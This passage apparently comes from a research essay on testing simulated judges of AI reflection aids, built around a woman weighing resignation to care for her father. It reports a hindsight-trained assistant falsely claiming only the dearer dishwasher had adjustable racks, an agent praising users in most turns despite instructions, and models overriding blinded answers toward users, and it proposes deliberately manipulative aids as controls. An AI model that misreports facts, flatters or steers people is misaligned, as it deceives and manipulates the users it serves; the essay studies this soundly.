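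One could let the world model see how each conversation affected Ruth, since someone acting out of guilt might have a worse year than someone who had made up her own mind. But then the simulated outcome would no longer be independent of the aid, because how well Ruth's year goes depends partly on what the aid has taught her to care about. This problem doesn't arise with a television, which has the same number of pixels whatever the customer believes.

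Hindsight can therefore help with some parts of Ruth's reflection more than others.

| Part of the reflection | Can a simulated outcome check it? | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| What a paid carer costs | Yes | Current local prices |
| How long her savings would last | Yes | Her accounts and realistic assumptions about spending |
| Which care options exist | Yes, if the check covers options she didn't choose | A list that the aid did not supply |
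| How fast her father's illness will progress | Only as a range | Medical evidence and many simulated years |
| Whether her father would accept a paid carer | Not reliably | His own answer |
| Whether she will regret resigning | Not independently | Her later values, which the aid may have changed |
| Whether her career matters more than time with him | No | No outcome settles it |

The third row reflects a fault in one of the paper's examples. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant said only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. A customer who learns only that the racks adjust has no reason to complain. Similarly, if an aid never mentions respite care, a simulated Ruth may look back on a hard but worthwhile year and praise the aid, without learning that she could have had every other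 weekend free. The developer would have to simulate the alternatives too, and show them to her before asking for a rating.

A language model can't work out from general knowledge how her father feels about a paid carer, though she could find out with one phone call to him. A world model that has to guess will use its expectations about what old men with Parkinson's disease want.

In the last two rows, more facts would not be enough, because the question is how to weigh them. Kanwal and Tran describe people's tendency to construct preferences on the spot, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues say in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is common in judgments about values. An account of the past year can therefore shape the answer, just as the wording of a question can. An account that opens with the promotion Ruth would have received may produce a different verdict from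 one that opens with her father laughing at breakfast, even if both are true.

Liang and colleagues suggest adapting hindsight to individual users, because the same outcome can be worth more to one person than to another. A short list of preferences might be enough for a shopper. For Ruth, the developer would need an account of how she weighs her career against her father, and the model's value prior would again fill in whatever she hadn't said.

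Many remarks in a real conversation combine a factual claim with a value judgment. "If you keep working, you'll be abandoning him" contains a factual claim about how many hours Ruth's father would spend alone or with a stranger, and a judgment that this would amount to abandoning him. A developer could separate the two and use a simulated year to check the hours. If the aid had said ten hours a day and the true figure was four, correcting it might change Ruth's mind without anyone having to decide what she owes him. But if ten hours was accurate, the remark would pass the check even though the judgment had not been tested.

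## Checking the simulated judge against people and controls

A developer has to compare a simulated judge with people who have used a reflection aid to find out whether the judge handles questions of value as people do. Most studies of reflection aids have been short and small, with no comparison group. Two recent randomized trials are exceptions, and their results favored different ways of reflecting.

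### Reflecting with an AI and reflecting alone

In a trial by Soh and colleagues (2026), young adults spent four days choosing a career goal, picking an obstacle to work on, planning three steps and imagining their future selves. Some did this in conversation with an AI agent based on GPT-4o, while others answered nearly the same questions in an online form that didn't respond. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with 277 people from a national sample, 224 of whom completed it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) reports the results and examines the conversations with the agent.

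Daily surveys showed progress in both groups, but in the larger study the people who had talked to the agent ended up slightly less settled than those who had used the form. Earlier studies of AI reflection tools had typically found that users felt engaged and thought more deeply, which suggested the agent might do better.

| Measure | Agent compared with form (standardized) |
|---|---|
| Exploring in depth | −0.08 |
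| Identifying with one's commitments | −0.07 |
| Making career commitments | −0.07 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

These differences are small, and whether they count as harm depends on what the aid is for. The program was meant to help people explore and then commit, so more doubt was a poor result. But Ruth might benefit from more doubt if she were about to resign without checking her savings. The researchers also had not registered career doubt as an outcome in advance, so the finding is exploratory.

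The conversations showed few signs of a problem. Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 turns and rated how sure participants sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. In the larger study, the average rating rose from 4.11 in the first turn of a session to 4.32 in the last. Participants who had the conversations wrote about as much as those who used the form, and 91% found the activities at least somewhat engaging.

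The agent followed some of its instructions much better than others. It kept 72% of its replies within a two-sentence limit. Its prompt also warned against being overly agreeable and told it to ask gently challenging questions, but it praised or reassured participants in 52% of its turns and challenged them in only 1.2%. More than half of the participants finished all four days without being challenged.

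Praise, the most obvious explanation, did not predict any outcome. Only one of 32 associations between participants' conversations and their final scores remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The more often the agent asked someone to settle on a goal, strategy or step, the more career doubt that person reported at the end (standardized coefficient 0.25, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.36). When participants didn't choose, which happened in 15% of their answers, the agent almost always asked again. The commitments that followed a second request were the most weakly worded in the study. The form, in contrast, presented each question once and accepted any answer.

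This doesn't prove that the pressure caused the doubt. Indecisive people would get more requests and might also end up with more doubt, even after adjusting for their initial doubt. The association was weaker and not statistically significant in the student sample, and nothing in the conversations predicted how people felt a month later.

The other trial favored the AI. It tested the part of Revel and Pénigaud's proposed AI Reflector that questions people about their own opinions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 people in the United States to one of three seven-minute activities: talking to an AI instructed to stay neutral and avoid praise, writing answers to three reflection questions by themselves, or watching an unrelated video. Participants then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial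 recognition, in groups of three.

A language model scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which covers how well people justify their views, how they treat opposing arguments and whether they look for common ground. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| | AI compared with video | AI compared with writing | Writing compared with video |
|---|---|---|---|
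| All 391 groups | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 303 groups with opposing views | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 88 groups without opposing views | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.04 |

The AI also affected when people changed their minds. During the seven minutes, 30% of those who talked to it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, the average change was about the same in all three conditions.

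This experiment has its own circularity because the same model, Gemma 4, ran the reflection conversations and scored the discussions. Although people wrote the messages it scored, it may have given higher scores to the kinds of argument it had just encouraged them to make.

The researchers checked the scores in two ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro rescored every message, and its group scores had a 0.88 correlation with Gemma's, but both models come from Google. People also rated a sample of 108 messages. On the 89 messages that both the human raters and Gemma considered relevant to the policy, the human and Gemma total scores had a 0.70 correlation but differed by more than a point on over half. The AI condition's advantage over the video was only 0.23 points, and the human check covered about 30 relevant messages per condition, which is too few to rule out a small bias in favor of people who had talked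 to the AI.

A smaller study, Wen and Ma's (2026) *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, comes closer to what Ruth needs. It compared AI guidance with questionnaire prompts among 111 Chinese university students. The AI guidance improved students' sense of authenticity and agency and made them clearer about their values, while the questionnaire improved the quality of their reasoning. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, but the results suggest that which aid seems better can depend on what researchers measure.

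### What a simulated judge would have had to predict

The two large trials used different models, instructions and outcomes, so their results don't contradict each other. But a simulated judge that always rated a conversation above a written exercise would have been wrong about careers and right about group discussions. To get both right, it would have had to predict that an agent that kept asking for decisions would leave people slightly less settled than a form did. It would also have had to predict that a neutral AI would improve a later discussion among people who disagreed, but make little difference among people who didn't.

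The conversations contained neither answer. The career sessions ended in more confident language, and the disadvantage appeared only when participants were compared with people who had used the form. A judge that reads one conversation at a time doesn't see how the same person would have felt after writing alone. In the policy experiment, the benefit appeared after the conversations, in what participants said to two strangers.

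The career effects are even harder to predict because they are small. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 1,570 people in each of two groups. A developer can run that many simulations cheaply, but even a slight bias toward conversation in the simulations would reverse the result.

A simulation might also miss the behavior linked to doubt. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the real users in about 1,000 conversations from 16 areas, including job applications and mental health. The simulated users gave more positive feedback, disclosed more about themselves and caused less friction. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to be "a human user" and 2,102 when given a persona written for the task. Liu and colleagues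 warn that tests with such users may make chatbots look better than they are. A simulated participant might have given the career agent a decision the first time it asked.

### What each safeguard leaves in place

Choosing a judge from another model family removes bias toward the aid's own model, but not the mistakes that strong models from different companies share. Nepal and colleagues chose models for coding their transcripts with a better method. Two people independently coded 200 turns for features such as advice, challenges and requests to decide. The researchers used a model for a feature only if its agreement with the human codes was no more than 0.05 below the two people's agreement with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. One model qualified for ten of the twelve features, and another for the remaining two.

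A developer could select a judge in the same way, question by question, and use it only for the questions on which it passes. But Nepal and colleagues' test left out turns on which the two human coders disagreed, so it was most lenient on the questions that were hardest to code. For challenges, agreement between the coders was only 0.34. It is also easier to tell whether an AI asked for a decision, which the transcript shows, than whether Ruth would stand by her decision.

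Another safeguard is to hide the aid's conversation from the judge so that its tone can't influence the score. Telling the judge to disregard the conversation is unlikely to be enough. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked two models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and compared the models' answers with those given without that information. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in log-odds, so a model that ignored the information would score zero.

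| What the researchers did | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told it not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told it to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked what it would decide if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Added a version without them and told it to use only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Most of these instructions reduced systematic favoritism toward particular groups, but all of them moved the models' answers further from the answers the models gave when they really lacked the information.

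Sending the question without the biasing information to a fresh copy of the model did work, because the copy could not be influenced by information it never received. Christian and Mazor report that access to such answers also greatly reduced sycophancy, although the models sometimes overrode the blinded copies' answers in the user's favor. The models were less dependable when they had to do the blinding themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know them, they consulted a copy in at most 35% of cases, and they sometimes left gendered pronouns in the question they sent.

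For Ruth, the developer should therefore remove the conversation instead of relying on the judge to disregard it. The developer could give a fresh copy of the judge her circumstances, the values she stated before using the aid, and her own reasons for resigning. The copy wouldn't see the aid's warm language directly, but some of it might survive in Ruth's reasons. If she writes that she can't leave her father with a stranger, she may be repeating the aid. The blinded copy also has the same value prior as the original.

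A more serious problem with hiding the conversation is that it hides the aid's conduct, which the developer wants to judge. Race and gender, by contrast, were irrelevant to the decisions that Christian and Mazor studied. Without the conversation, Ruth's two stories look the same. One solution is to have one judge score her decision without seeing the conversation, and a second judge score the conversation. If the second judge also scores the decision and is much more favorable than the first, people should look at that case, because the conversation may have contained useful information or may have swayed the second judge.

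The developer could show the judge how Ruth has judged other cases, so that it relies less on its value prior. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 32 trained annotators who compared pairs of chatbot replies. A model read up to eight of one annotator's earlier choices, in some versions with that person's spoken explanations, and predicted new ones. The annotators could prefer either reply or neither, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

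The version that He and colleagues recommend, which used eight choices with explanations, raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% when annotators compared replies for harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% when they compared them for helpfulness. Examples from the person whose choices the model was predicting worked better than examples from someone else, so the model was learning something about the individual. But overall, the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing that person's most common answer. People who often chose "neither" were harder to predict, especially on helpfulness, and undecided people may be the most likely to use a reflection aid.

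He and colleagues did not ask the annotators to judge the same replies again later, so the study can't show how consistent each annotator's judgments were. It also didn't cover judgments that people had reconsidered. Ruth made her past choices before the reflection that the aid is supposed to prompt. If the simulated Ruth follows those choices closely, she will object to any aid that changed the real Ruth's mind, but if she departs from them, the model determines how far.

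A judge could also refuse to answer when it has no evidence about the person. *Sycamore* (Nguyen, van den Brandt and Gehlenborg, 2026) built this rule into seven simulated scientists who evaluated a search engine for genomics charts. For each question, the system looked for similar passages in interviews with real genomics specialists. If no passage was similar enough, the simulated scientist had to decline to answer. Otherwise, it had to cite the specialists whose interviews it drew on.

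The simulated scientists built with interview evidence declined 6 to 9 times in 13 turns. Seven others, built without it, never declined, and all ranked three ways to search in the same order. Of those with evidence, four preferred to search by the chart's code and three by image. This was somewhat closer to the views of seven human experts, who had generally preferred images. However, the two simulated groups also had different role descriptions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence.

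With this rule, a simulated Ruth would have to decline if nothing in her record showed how much of her career she would give up for her father. This prevents the model from presenting a guess as her opinion. But text similar to a question isn't necessarily enough to answer it. A passage in which Ruth says she loves her father could count as relevant to whether she should resign, and the model would still have to guess her answer. Nguyen and colleagues also exempted purely subjective preferences from the rule, and many questions for a simulated Ruth would be about those. A developer would have to remove that exemption and accept that the judge might decline most of the questions that matter.

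### Bad aids and later answers

All these safeguards change the judge or what it receives, whereas a negative control tests whether the judge notices a bad aid. Li and colleagues controlled for time by having some people watch an unrelated video for seven minutes instead of reflecting on the policy. The video would be an easy test for a simulated judge, which would only have to recognize that it isn't a reflection aid. A better negative control would be a polite, well-written conversation that only repeats what Ruth said.

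Manipulation needs a separate control. The sycophantic chatbots in the experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues are a start, because people's reactions to them are already recorded. A simulation of users as they are should react as those people did, but a simulated deliberator who knows about the flattery should be more critical.

A brief search found no trial of a reflection aid built to push people toward a particular answer. Such a trial should include aids slanted in both directions. If the judge objects when an aid pressures Ruth to keep her job but not when it pressures her to resign, the difference reveals the judge's value prior. A trial with only one slanted aid might miss this if the aid happened to push against the judge's preferences. Researchers should also vary how obvious the pressure is, because a judge that catches "a good daughter would stay" may miss an aid that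 asks about Ruth's father's loneliness five times.

Negative controls don't depend on the judge's own account of its reliability, but they cover only faults that someone thought to build in. If a language model writes the controls, it may produce the kinds of manipulation that a related judge detects most easily.

Delayed follow-up means asking the real person later instead of simulating their later self. It can show whether a change lasts. In the experiment with value questionnaires, for example, the shift had faded by the end of the next dilemma. Follow-up doesn't solve the changed-user problem, since Ruth may still approve of whatever changed her. People also drop out. Of the 107 people whose conversations Nepal and colleagues could compare with their final scores, 89 answered the survey a month later.

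### A validation protocol for Ruth's case

A trial could combine these methods. It might recruit 800 employed adults with ageing parents and have them imagine being in Ruth's position, using a written case based on hers, because it would be wrong to use a manipulative AI on people who are about to give up real jobs. Before agreeing to take part, they would learn that some sessions are deliberately one-sided and that they will find out at the end which kind they had. This warning may put them on their guard, but withholding it would be harder to justify.

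1. Participants fill in a values questionnaire and give their opinions, with reasons, on 20 short dilemmas. They do this before using any AI, so that the aid can't influence the record.
2. The researchers randomly assign 200 people to each of four sessions. One group uses the aid being tested and another writes answers to the same questions alone. The third uses an aid that plays on guilt and never mentions respite care. The fourth uses an aid that plays on fear of losing one's independence and never mentions that the father would rather have his daughter.
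3. Participants say what they would do and how satisfied they are with the session.
4. A month later, they receive a fact sheet, the record of their own session and notes from independent reviewers on anything it left out or any pressure it applied. They then rate from 0 to 10 how far they approve of the way the session influenced them.

The simulator receives each person's early answers, the session and the fact sheet, and predicts the rating from step 4. It doesn't receive the reviewers' notes, because a developer testing a new aid wouldn't have any, so it has to detect the pressure without them. The researchers also have it simulate its own sessions and predict ratings from those, since developers would want to use it without human conversations. They publicly register both sets of predictions, the model version and the prompts before the follow-up begins. For comparison, they also register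 two simple predictions. One gives every session the same average rating, and the other uses only how generously each person rated other things at the start.

They also state in advance what would disqualify the simulator. If people rate a slanted aid at least one point below the aid being tested, and the 95% interval for that gap excludes zero, the simulator must predict at least half of the gap. If it fails for either slanted aid, the developer may not use it to approve aids for decisions like this one.

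With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Session | People's approval after a month | Simulator's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Aid being tested | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Writing alone | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Aid slanted toward resigning | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Aid slanted toward keeping the job | 5.0 | 5.2 |

People marked down the aid slanted toward resigning by 1.7 points, but the simulator marked it down by only 0.3. This failure disqualifies the simulator, even though it detected the other slant. Averaging the results for the two slanted aids would have hidden the failure, because the simulator's average markdown of 1.25 points is more than half the human average of 1.75.

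The simulator also predicted that the aid being tested would score 1.8 points higher than writing alone, but people rated the two about equally. The rule doesn't cover this error, even though a developer who believed the prediction would build a chatbot when a sheet of questions would have worked as well.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 and 160 people in each group return after a month, the 95% interval for a difference extends about 0.55 points either way. A study of that size could detect a one-point gap, but not effects as small as those in the career trial. Passing the test would show only that the simulator can detect these two slants in this kind of decision. It would need another test for subtler slants or for decisions about having children.

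The human ratings could also fail. Even after reading the notes, participants might approve of the slanted aids as much as the one being tested. In that case the trial couldn't show whether the simulator was right. The slants might have been too weak to matter, or so strong that people no longer objected. Comparing the groups given opposite slants would help to show which. If most people in one group chose to resign, most in the other chose to stay, and both groups were equally happy with how they had decided, their approval would be a poor standard for checking the simulator. The researchers could then check whether people knew about respite care before they read the fact sheet, and how many changed their decision after reading it.

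Human reviewers would disagree too, as the coders of the career conversations did about challenges. Some might also share the aid's assumptions about family duty, even if the researchers recruited people from different backgrounds.

Paying 800 people for an hour and a half each would cost $24,000 at Li and colleagues' rate of $20 an hour. Reviewing the 600 AI conversations at ten minutes each would take another 100 hours. If an independent group kept the human answers private so that no one could tune a model to them, developers could test new simulators on the same sessions and avoid repeating much of this expense and work.

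The remaining weakness is that people imagining Ruth's position don't have a father who needs them or a salary to lose. Researchers could run a second trial with people facing the real choice, but it could include only the aid being tested and the writing exercise, so it would still not show whether the simulator detects manipulation when someone's job and father are at stake.
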